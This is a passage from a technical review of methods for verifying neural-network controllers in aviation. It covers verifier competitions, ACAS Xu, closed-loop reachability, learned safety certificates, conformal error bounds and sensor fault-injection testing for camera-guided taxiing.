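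Linear bounds can reach this answer without splitting. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives

(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The differences cancel because the lines preserve the link between the two terms, which the intervals lost.

Linear bounds can also be too loose. The output of ReLU(a − b) − 2ReLU(a − b − 0.5) rises to 0.5 when a exceeds b by half a degree, then falls. The best linear bounds prove only that the output is at most 0.75, which is not enough to verify a required limit of 0.6. Splitting the problem by the sign of a − b lowers the bound to 0.5 in one half and 0 in the other, which proves the requirement.

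Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier bounds the output over the whole range, splits the range if the result is inconclusive, and bounds each part. In the worst case, every ReLU whose sign is uncertain doubles the number of parts, so 300 such ReLUs would give about 10⁹⁰ parts. Over a small input range, most signs are fixed, so the search is much shorter.

A verifier is complete if it can prove or disprove every property it checks, given enough time. Branch and bound and mixed-integer linear programming can both be complete. Mixed-integer linear programming uses a 0-1 variable for each ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign, and a general optimiser does the search. A single pass of linear bounds is fast but incomplete.

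Sensor error changes the range of readings the verifier has to cover. Suppose a learned controller must never command nose-up when the true angle of attack is above 12 degrees. The network reads the measured angle, so if the vane can read 1 degree low, the proof has to cover every reading above 11 degrees.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives a good idea of scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card, and solved 3,164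 of the 3,373 regular problems.

| Problem set | Networks | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs, about 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | Learned safety certificates, 2 to 6 inputs, up to 4,000 parameters | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers, 3,072 inputs, up to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | 38 of 60 |

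An angle-of-attack controller with a handful of inputs is therefore well within what current verifiers can handle. Networks that read images are harder to verify, although the last row makes them look harder than they are because its designer deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve before. In that problem set, each pixel can change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so even a successful proof would not cover a frozen or dirty camera.

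Verifiers can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened once with α,β-CROWN and 94 times with NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second without a recorded error. An error-free record in a competition is weak evidence that a tool is sound, so a reviewer should ask for the same result from a second, independently written verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that other software can check.

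### ACAS Xu and the limits of single-network proofs

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its design used a large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes an array of 45 networks, each for one combination of the previous advisory and a time parameter. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and outputs five scores, and the lowest score determines the advisory.

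The 2018 work used Reluplex, an early verifier, to check regions of the input space. The networks were completely safe in some regions, but in others only certain advisories were safe. The work also found inputs that led to wrong advisories, and experts on the system confirmed that they were wrong.

According to Ladner and colleagues, verification runs originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 standard problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the requirement in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

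Each of these results concerns one network at one moment, but whether two aircraft avoid each other depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move from one advisory to the next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed an approximation of the closed loop. They rounded the state to a grid and worked backward from unsafe states to find earlier states that could lead to them.

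The analysis used assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. It still found the compressed prototype unsafe. Allowing for sensor errors could not remove these unsafe cases, because an error of zero is always possible. The finding applies to an early prototype, but it is good evidence that verifying separate properties of a network does not guarantee a safe flight.

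### Carrying true and measured states forward together

A closed-loop proof has to follow two sets of states, because the aircraft moves according to its true state while the controller responds to the measured one. The calculation repeats these steps:

1. Start with all the true states the aircraft could be in.
2. Add every permitted sensor error to obtain all possible measurements.
3. Use a network verifier to bound the commands for those measurements.
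4. Move the true states forward under those commands, using a model of the aircraft.
5. Return to step 2 and add the sensor error again.

Suppose the network on the invented aircraft has learned to hold an angle of attack of 8 degrees. Every 0.1 seconds it commands

u = −4(α̂ − 8) − 4q̂

where α̂ and q̂ are the measured angle and rate. The true angle starts between 7 and 9 degrees and the true rate between −1 and 1 degree per second. The sensors can be wrong by 1 degree and 1 degree per second. The table compares a calculation that keeps a separate range for each quantity with one that keeps the relations between them.

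| Time | Highest angle, separate ranges | Highest angle, relations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0° | 9.0° |
| 0.2 seconds | 9.5° | 9.2° |
| 0.4 seconds | 10.9° | 9.4° |
| 0.6 seconds | 13.0° | 9.5° |
| 0.8 seconds | 15.9° | 9.6° |

Separate ranges for the angle and the command do not record that a high angle leads to a nose-down command. The calculation therefore combines the highest angle with the strongest nose-up command, and the next step starts from the enlarged ranges, so the over-approximation accumulates. After 0.8 seconds the calculation can no longer rule out a stall, although the aircraft's angle never exceeds 10 degrees, however long it flies. The angle approaches 10 degrees when both sensors constantly read too low by the maximum amount.

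Verification tools limit this growth by describing the sets in ways that preserve such relations, for example as zonotopes or star sets, which express every quantity in terms of shared variables. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps but takes more computation. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) note in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that the growing error still limits how far ahead predictions are precise enough to use. For their drone monitor, they propose calculating reachable sets before the flight, for up to about 5 to 20 seconds ahead, and storing them in tables.

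The designer of the protection can use the tighter result for the invented aircraft to show that the protection never interrupts this task while the sensors are healthy. The true rate never exceeds about 3.2 degrees per second, so the measured angle stays below 11 degrees and the measured rate stays below 5 degrees per second. At that rate, with the margin for healthy sensors, the monitor would not switch before 11.7 degrees.

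The same calculation can include a frozen vane. After the freeze, the measured angle stays constant while the true angle keeps changing. The lowest possible reading on this flight is 5 degrees. If the vane freezes there and the gyroscope reads 1 degree per second low, the network would raise the angle by at most 4 degrees per second. The detector then has about 2 seconds to find the fault and still leave room for a recovery. It had only 0.19 seconds in the earlier calculation, which started with a faster rotation and allowed any command.

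Using this extra time makes the monitor's timing depend on the network behaving as the proof assumes, so the network and the computer that runs it need the same level of assurance as the monitor. A designer who wants to retrain the network freely should keep the shorter detection time.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for a fixed controller

The Hamilton-Jacobi game described earlier lets the controller choose the best command for the true state. A real controller sees only measurements, so that guarantee does not apply to it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the difficulty by fixing the controller before the calculation. No choice of command remains, and the opponent chooses both the disturbance d and the sensor error e. With π for the controller, the aircraft moves according to

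ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d)

and the solver uses H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d). The result is the set of starting states from which this particular controller stays safe for every permitted error, up to the chosen time horizon and the accuracy of the grid. If the controller is simple, the solver can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the possible commands, which is safe but can make the result too cautious.

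They first analysed an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and widened the error bounds until the proof failed. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered 99.68 percent of the measured errors. At 99.7 percent the proof failed for the original steering gains but succeeded for others. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds, so a designer could compare many gains.

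The 99.68 percent is the share of measured errors that fell within the proof's bounds, not a probability of safety. The proof allows the worst error within those bounds at every moment, which is much harsher than normal operation. But with one independent image per second, about 6 percent of 20-second runs would include an error outside the bounds, and the proof would not apply to them. Real images could also produce larger errors than simulated ones.

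The second case was a rover that navigates around obstacles in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second, until it switches on its headlights, which resets both to zero. The researchers analysed a conventional controller and a network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's commands on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and the reachability calculation took another 20 seconds. More starting states were potentially unsafe with the network than with the conventional controller, partly because the network imitated it imperfectly and partly because the bounds on the network's commands were loose. The researchers also used the results to work out how long the rover could safely drive before it needed its lights.

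For the conventional controller, they compared the proof with 10,000 random simulations from every grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states, even though their estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs. Random errors probably cancel out over time, while the most dangerous errors keep pushing in the same direction, as on the invented aircraft. Designers of sensor-fault tests should therefore include constant biases as well as random noise, and should not assume that a stable failure estimate means they have found the worst case.

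Lin and colleagues also measured how over-approximation accumulates in NNV 2.0, a widely used set-propagation tool. On a simplified version of the rover problem, its unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their advantage depends on a grid, which limits the number of states, and they chose the example and settings themselves. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, offers a more neutral comparison. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes its category for neural network controllers combined with a model of the machine. VNN-COMP rankings do not measure how well a tool handles this combination, because much of the error can come from propagating the machine's motion.

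### Learned safety certificates

A safety certificate, such as a control barrier function described earlier, is a function whose values prove that a machine stays safe. When no formula for a certificate is available, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate. The network's output h(x) must meet two conditions: every state x where h(x) ≥ 0 lies within the limits, and from every such state the backup controller takes the machine to another state where h(x) ≥ 0.

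To check these conditions, engineers combine the certificate, the backup controller and a model of the machine into one network. A verifier then searches for a state that breaks either condition. The Cersyve problems in VNN-COMP have this form. In 2026, three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six, so a trained certificate can't be relied on until a verifier has checked it.

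#### Checking a certificate during operation

Neural certificates become hard to verify as the networks grow. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, trained certificates for one satellite approaching another, a problem with six state variables. Full verification took 50 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not finished after two hours.

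Their monitor instead checks only the part of the certificate that covers states the satellite might soon reach. At each step, it uses known limits on the commands to calculate a region containing every state reachable within a set time. If this region touches the unsafe set, the monitor looks for the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe set. A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces on which it is linear, so the monitor can quickly check the conditions on each piece of the boundary that the satellite could reach. If the conditions fail on any piece, a backup takes over.

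The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, compared with a control interval of 100 milliseconds. For a faulty certificate with 16 layers, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can be good enough for the next few seconds, so the absence of warnings does not prove that the certificate is valid everywhere.

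The guarantee requires every check to finish within one control interval, and an average check time cannot establish that. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where there are more pieces to examine, and that the backup may then start too late. Envelope protection also intervenes most often near this boundary. The monitor treats the observed state as exact. A designer could allow for bounded sensor errors by starting the prediction from a box of possible states, but the larger region would contain more pieces to check.

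#### Training certificates that are easier to verify

Another approach improves the certificate before deployment. The usual training method searches for individual states that violate the certificate's conditions, retrains the network on them, and runs the verifier when it finds no more. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for whole regions of violations instead. The software samples the state space, marks each state that breaks a condition, fits decision trees that outline the bad regions, and draws training examples from those regions. The trees only guide the training, so a complete verifier still has to prove the final certificate.

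| Task | States | Safe states certified, old and new method | Total time in seconds, old and new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9%, 97.4% | 219, 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3%, 94.6% | 5,793, 1,287 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9%, 45.0% | 8,326, 1,970 |
| Model race car | 4 | None within 150 minutes, 61.6% | Timed out, 1,729 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0%, 69.9% | 7,955, 1,732 |

These figures are averages over three random starts, with small networks of two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The gain in speed is convincing, but the percentages matter more for envelope protection because they measure how much of the truly safe region the certificate covers. For the cart and pole, a protection that relied on the certificate would have to refuse more than half of the states from which the backup could keep the machine safe. Clement and colleagues attribute this weak result to their trees,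 whose box-shaped regions fit curved boundaries poorly.

They then used the race car's certificate as a safety filter. In five simulated runs with disturbances in the measured heading and free space, the ordinary controller hit an obstacle every time, the backup alone hit one in four runs, and the filter prevented all collisions. The filter also worked on a real model car with six obstacles. But the software braked whenever the predicted state left the certified set, and the proof does not cover braking. The runs are therefore encouraging evidence for the whole design, but they don't show how much the certificate contributed and how much the braking did.

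The formal guarantee assumes that the filter knows the exact state and that a learned model matches the real car under the backup controller. The researchers suggest adding a margin for model errors. A margin for sensor errors would require a calculation similar to Dean and colleagues' and would shrink the certified region further.

| Proof | Assumption about the state data | Assumption about the machine |
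|---|---|---|
| Single-network verification | Every input stays within the stated range | None, because only the network is checked |
| Bak and Tran | Perfect sensors | Ideal manoeuvres |
| Lin and colleagues | Errors within known bounds, which may grow with time | Known equations and bounded disturbances |
| Henzinger and colleagues | The observed state is exact | Known equations and command limits |
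| Clement and colleagues | The observed state is exact | The learned model is exact under the backup |

### How a correct proof can mislead

The model of the machine may be wrong. On the invented aircraft, the proof puts the maximum angle at 10 degrees. If the real airflow adds an unmodelled nose-up acceleration of 8 degrees per second squared, the controller can settle at 12 degrees, and further work on the network would not reveal this. The risk is greater when engineers replace the machine's equations with a trained network to suit the verifier. One VNN-COMP problem set does this for a small quadrotor, so its stability proofs apply to the trained approximation of the quadrotor's motion.

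Failed sensors often produce data outside the proof's assumptions. The same proof allows an error of 1 degree in the vane, so it does not cover a vane that freezes at 7 degrees. The controller would read an angle below its target and raise the nose at about 1 degree per second, and the wing would stall after about 8 seconds. Missing data can be worse, because if the software replaces a missing angle with zero, the controller commands full nose-up and takes the wing from 8 to 15 degrees in just over a second. A reviewer should compare the input ranges in the proof with the fault specification line by line, including any values the software substitutes for missing data.

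Because of rounding, a proof may also fail to hold for the software in flight. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while a computer keeps a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues describe how this mismatch affected earlier competitions, where the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a requirement only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a requirement that another had apparently refuted. In 2026 the organisers re-ran each counterexample in a fixed software version. Counterexamples that met the conditions only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

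A rounding error of 0.0001 hardly matters in a pitch command. ACAS Xu, however, chooses the advisory with the lowest of five scores, so an error that small could turn the aircraft the other way when two scores are almost equal. Engineers can guard against this by proving the requirement with a margin larger than the rounding error and by comparing the verified network with the compiled version on the flight computer. The tool PyRAT can also account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

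A verifier checks the controller over the whole stated range, including the edge of the envelope where training data are thin, so it can find bad commands in places where the controller learned little. But if the aircraft model was built from the same thin data, the verifier cannot detect the model's errors. A controller trained and verified on a simulator like the one Foster and colleagues examined could therefore pass every check and still fail in the air. Error bounds measured on a test set have the same weakness, because they apply only to conditions like those in the set.

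Flight data can test many of these assumptions together. Engineers take a state recorded by reference instruments, calculate the set of states that the proof allows one step later, and check whether the next recorded state lies inside it. If that state lies outside the set by more than the reference instruments' error, the model, the sensor bounds or the flight software differs from what the proof assumed.

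## Gathering statistical evidence where no error bound can be proved

Engineers can often use an angle-of-attack vane's mechanics and service record to justify a limit on its error. A camera or laser scanner delivers thousands of numbers at once, and no such argument covers everything that can go wrong with them. Engineers instead have to measure the errors on a sample and then argue that operation will resemble the sample.

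### Why cameras resist a worst-case bound

A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers. To bound a network's worst error, an engineer first has to describe every image the camera could deliver from a given position. If the description allows any value in any pixel, it includes images with no runway in them, and no useful bound exists. If it limits the change in each pixel, as GUARDIAN's does, it covers electronic noise but leaves out most of what degrades real camera images. Fog washes out the whole image, low sun turns part of it white, and an insect on the lens hides a patch. Each of these has too many variants to list.

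Some researchers replace the camera with a program that generates images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and Corso (2021) trained a network to turn an aircraft's position and heading into a plausible runway image. They joined this network to the controller to form a single network with few enough inputs for a verifier to handle. They proved that the controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway and guides it toward the centre.

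The proof covers the images the generator produces. Two of the generator's inputs represent all the variation between images from the same position. Neither has a clear physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather conditions the proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting.

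Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification procedure on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, dividing the starting states into 10,000 cells. With an older generator of grey images, the procedure decided every cell in 1,043 hours of GPU time, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had left 38 percent of the cells undecided with the same generator. With their own generator of colour images, the new procedure had decided just over 80 percent after 550 hours. They trained and tested this generator on simulated images, however, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The proof therefore covers only the images the generator can produce, and extending it to a real camera still depends on statistical evidence.

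### TaxiNet and the Collins demonstration

Much of the research on camera-guided aircraft uses TaxiNet, a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Like the network in Lin and colleagues' taxiing example, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a simple controller turns these estimates into steering. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analysed a version with 24 layers, whose average errors on 11,108 test images were 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. Katz and Corso studied a much smaller network that reads grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, so results for "TaxiNet" do not all concern the same network.

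Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a run-time assurance system around a network for this task. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes its four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up measured velocity to track the distance from the centreline | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline from edges and patterns, without a neural network | When satellite data are missing or less accurate |
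| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after a temporary intervention |

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a second component sets the speed to normal, slow or stopped. Driving slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

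To provoke failures, the engineers used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is a good test of whether monitors can contain a defective network, but it does not give a failure rate, and the sensors did not fail. The computer vision monitor relies on a camera, and the system uses its estimate to correct the satellite monitor's position. If it shares the network's camera, a dirty lens could cause errors in the network and both of the preferred monitors. A reviewer should ask for a test with a dirty lens. The halt command also has no equivalent in flight.

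### Calculating the probability of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often a taxiing aircraft would break its limits. They divided the distance from the centreline into five classes and the heading into three, then counted how often the network reported each class for each true class in the test images. They replaced the camera and network with the resulting table of probabilities, added simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and used a program to calculate the probability that the aircraft would break its limits within a given number of steps. The network's size does not matter because the calculation uses only its error rates.

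The table shows that the network identified the aircraft's direction correctly in 95.7 percent of images when the aircraft pointed left, but in only 51.6 percent when it pointed right. The researchers suspect that the camera's position caused the difference.

The analysis assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the test images represent it. It also samples the error at each step independently. If an aircraft keeps pointing right, the probability of ten wrong readings in a row under this model is 0.484¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,400. A smear on the lens could cause the same wrong reading in all ten images, so this calculation can greatly underestimate the probability when a fault persists.

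Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, examined the assumption about the mix. They split the images into bright and dark and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given a probability of at least 90 percent that it started on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

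| Light | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and much too low for one in the dark. The absolute values depend on a coarse model of the aircraft, so the comparison between rows is more trustworthy than any single row. Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order of light and dark, but it covers only conditions for which someone has collected images.

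Another way to estimate the probability is to simulate complete runs. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test in which the aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off, with random noise in every pixel. It had to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of travel, with a probability of at least 90 percent. The method needed 381 runs to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points, and the aircraft failed the requirement. The number of runs grows with the square of the precision, so an estimate to within 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence would take 3.8 million runs.

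### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one, whatever the distribution of the errors. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys its use in autonomous systems, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to the taxiing task, with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. For a network that estimates the distance from the centreline, the steps are:

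1. Collect n images for which the true distance is known. The network must not have seen any of them in training, because its errors on those are unusually small.
2. Calculate the size of the network's error on each image.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable probability that a new error exceeds the bound. Sort the errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. In operation, assume that the true distance lies within this error of the estimate.

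With 199 images and δ = 5 percent, the position is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and in 190 of those places it is no larger than the bound.

This argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition, but video frames from a single run do not, because 199 frames of the same taxiway in the same light provide little information about tomorrow's light.

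Even when the condition holds, the 95 percent is an average over both the calibration sets an engineer might have collected and operating conditions such as lighting. About one calibration set in twenty gives a bound that new errors exceed nearly 8 percent of the time. And if a sixth of all images are dark, a bound that holds for 99 percent of bright images and only 75 percent of dark ones still reaches 95 percent overall.

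Envelope protection needs an error bound that holds throughout a run. Suppose the run has 100 steps and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance that the bound fails at any point. Dividing this equally allows a 0.01 percent chance of failure at each step, so δ = 0.0001. The bound's position in the ranking of errors cannot exceed the number of cases, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1, or 9,999. With exactly 9,999 cases, the bound at each step is the largest error in the sample, so a single bad image can determine it.

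The designer can avoid this by using one number per run, the largest error in any of its 100 steps. The 1 percent then applies to whole runs, and 99 calibration runs are enough. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) explains that this is valid if the runs are exchangeable, even when errors within a run depend on one another. Using whole runs also suits lasting faults better than treating every image separately. It does not help with aviation's smallest probabilities, though, because a bound that may fail in one run in a billion needs almost a billion calibration runs.

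### When operation stops resembling the calibration data

Suppose an engineer calibrates the vanes on the invented aircraft in normal flight and obtains an error bound of 1 degree. The vanes then freeze at 4 degrees while the wing's actual angle of attack rises to 11. The error is now 7 degrees, but the stored bound is still 1. The bound was calculated correctly, but it no longer applies because the frozen vanes don't produce readings under the same conditions as in calibration.

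Moving to the edge of the envelope has the same effect, even without a fault. For example, the error in the A320 research aircraft's lift prediction was several times larger near the stall than it typically was in rapid elevator steps. An error bound based on ordinary flights would therefore be too small where the protection has to act.

Changing the controller can break the condition too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this problem for a vehicle near pedestrians. A new safety margin changes how the vehicle drives, so pedestrians react differently, and their new behaviour requires another margin. On an aircraft, a new margin or a retrained network changes which angles and rates occur, and therefore which sensor errors occur.

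One of several proposed repairs is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current operation. If 4 of 199 cases come from angles above 12 degrees and the aircraft is now flying there, only those four count. A 95 percent bound needs at least 19 cases, so the method cannot give one. If a fault is absent from the calibration data, there are no cases to reweight. The weights also depend on how the calibration data differ statistically from the operating data. This difference is hard to evaluate for data with many dimensions, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes, and images are an extreme case.

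A second repair assumes that the shift has a known maximum size, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) do in different settings. In a simple version, the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points. The engineer can then keep a 95 percent guarantee by calibrating for 98 percent, using the 196th smallest of 199 errors instead of the 190th. This is a sound way to allow for modest changes. A fault that affects 3 percent of flights would also satisfy the assumption, but only on average over all flights, and every reading may be wrong on an affected flight. The engineer also has to justify the 3-point limit, which is hardly easier than justifying a bound on the error itself.

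Adaptive methods widen the bound after each miss, when an error exceeds the bound, and narrow it otherwise. They control the long-run share of misses, but *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* notes that they generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the controlled system. Suppose each miss widens the bound on the invented aircraft by 0.1 degrees. At 25 checks a second, the bound grows by at most 2.5 degrees per second. If the vanes freeze while the nose rises at 10 degrees per second, the error grows four times as fast as the bound can. These methods also need the true angle after each check to detect a miss, and an aircraft that had this value would use it directly.

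Faults in the specification are better injected during calibration, with a separate bound kept for each condition, much as Watson and colleagues separated light from dark. The monitor then has to detect which condition applies. A clock and a light sensor can identify darkness, but identifying a frozen vane requires the fault detection described earlier.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the data used in development. A confidence monitor estimates how likely the network's output is to be correct. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of learned avionics, states that performance guarantees require inputs to fit the expected distribution. This requirement is reasonable, but the detectors used to check it also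 make errors.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested such a check on TaxiNet. From the activity of neurons in the last layers before the output, they derived rules that predict when an estimate will be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops. The check accepted 82 percent of the images. Their published counts for the heading show how well it separated correct readings from wrong ones:

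| Heading class from the network | Images accepted | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,935 | 840 |
| Wrong | 2,190 | 1,143 |

The check caught about a third of the wrong readings and rejected 11 percent of the correct ones. Accuracy among the accepted images rose from 70 to 76 percent. These rates are only an approximate measure of the rules, because a wrong class does not always mean an error above 5 degrees. The check still improves the network, but not enough for a protection to rely on it alone. Taking another image also helps less than the model predicts, because the model assumes that each new image has the same independent chance of passing, while a dirty lens would affect the next image too.

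Conformal prediction can set a detector's threshold. An engineer scores how unusual each of 99 familiar images is and uses the highest score as the threshold. A new familiar image then scores above it with a probability of at most 1 percent. At one image a second, that is a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Reducing this to one in ten hours would take about 36,000 calibration images. No similar calculation bounds the rate of missed faults, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar images, and a detection rate measured on fog does not apply to a cracked lens.

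Some faults produce inputs that look normal. For example, a detector that checks one image at a time will accept a sharp image from a frozen camera. To detect this fault, the monitor has to compare the change between successive images with the aircraft's measured speed, just as it compares a vane's readings with those of the gyroscopes to detect a frozen vane.

Confidence monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose such monitors for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Each assumption gets its own monitor, and a logical formula combines their results. For example, when the vehicle detects no obstacle, its safety depends on not having missed one, and the accuracy of the distance to an obstacle is irrelevant.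 The formula printed in the paper swaps two of the assumptions, so a monitor built from it would check for false detections when the vehicle had detected nothing. A reviewer should check such formulas case by case.

Ruchkin and colleagues warn against multiplying the confidences as if they were independent. One blurred sonar image can hide a real obstacle, create a false one and produce a meaningless distance. The mistake is most serious when engineers count monitors as backups for each other. If two monitors each miss 5 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25 percent of faults. If blur defeats both at once, they can both miss as many as 5 percent.

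### Planning a fault-injection campaign

In a fault-injection campaign, testers corrupt the sensor data and observe how the controller and protection respond. The fault specification determines which faults they inject. For a camera, these include patches of dirt, glare, changes in brightness, delay, missing images and a frozen image, each with a size and a starting time. The tests should concentrate on flight conditions at the edge of the envelope and on fast manoeuvres, where there is least time to recover.

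Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. One hundred positions for a patch of dirt, five sizes, 24 times of day, 20 starting positions and ten headings make 2.4 million runs, which would take more than four years on one simulator at a minute each. Random sampling needs fewer runs, but if failures occur in only 1 in 10,000 combinations, it still takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

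A search uses each result to choose the next test. It needs a score that measures how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest margin to the 15-degree limit on the invented aircraft. Runs that peak at 9 and 14.5 degrees both pass, but the search would look for a failure near the 14.5-degree run.

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, describe such a search by NASA and Boeing researchers on the camera-guided taxiing task. It ran in the flight simulator X-Plane:

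1. The software fits a statistical model that predicts the largest deviation from the centreline for given starting conditions.
2. It selects new conditions where the prediction is close to the safety limit and another run would be informative.
3. The simulator runs them, and the software updates the model with the results.

About half of the runs succeeded with a limit of 40 feet, and runs that started left of the centreline did much better. When the researchers varied the time of day, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The training images were bright, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture.

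He and colleagues then placed a black square over part of the image to represent dirt or an insect. In many places it had no effect. It was dangerous near the horizon and most dangerous close to the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. They used a map of these effects to design a monitor that weighs an obstruction by its position, because one that reacted to every spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms. The map is useful because no one could have guessed it from the network's design, but it applies only to that network, and retraining could move the dangerous regions. Real dirt is also blurred and partly transparent, unlike a black square.

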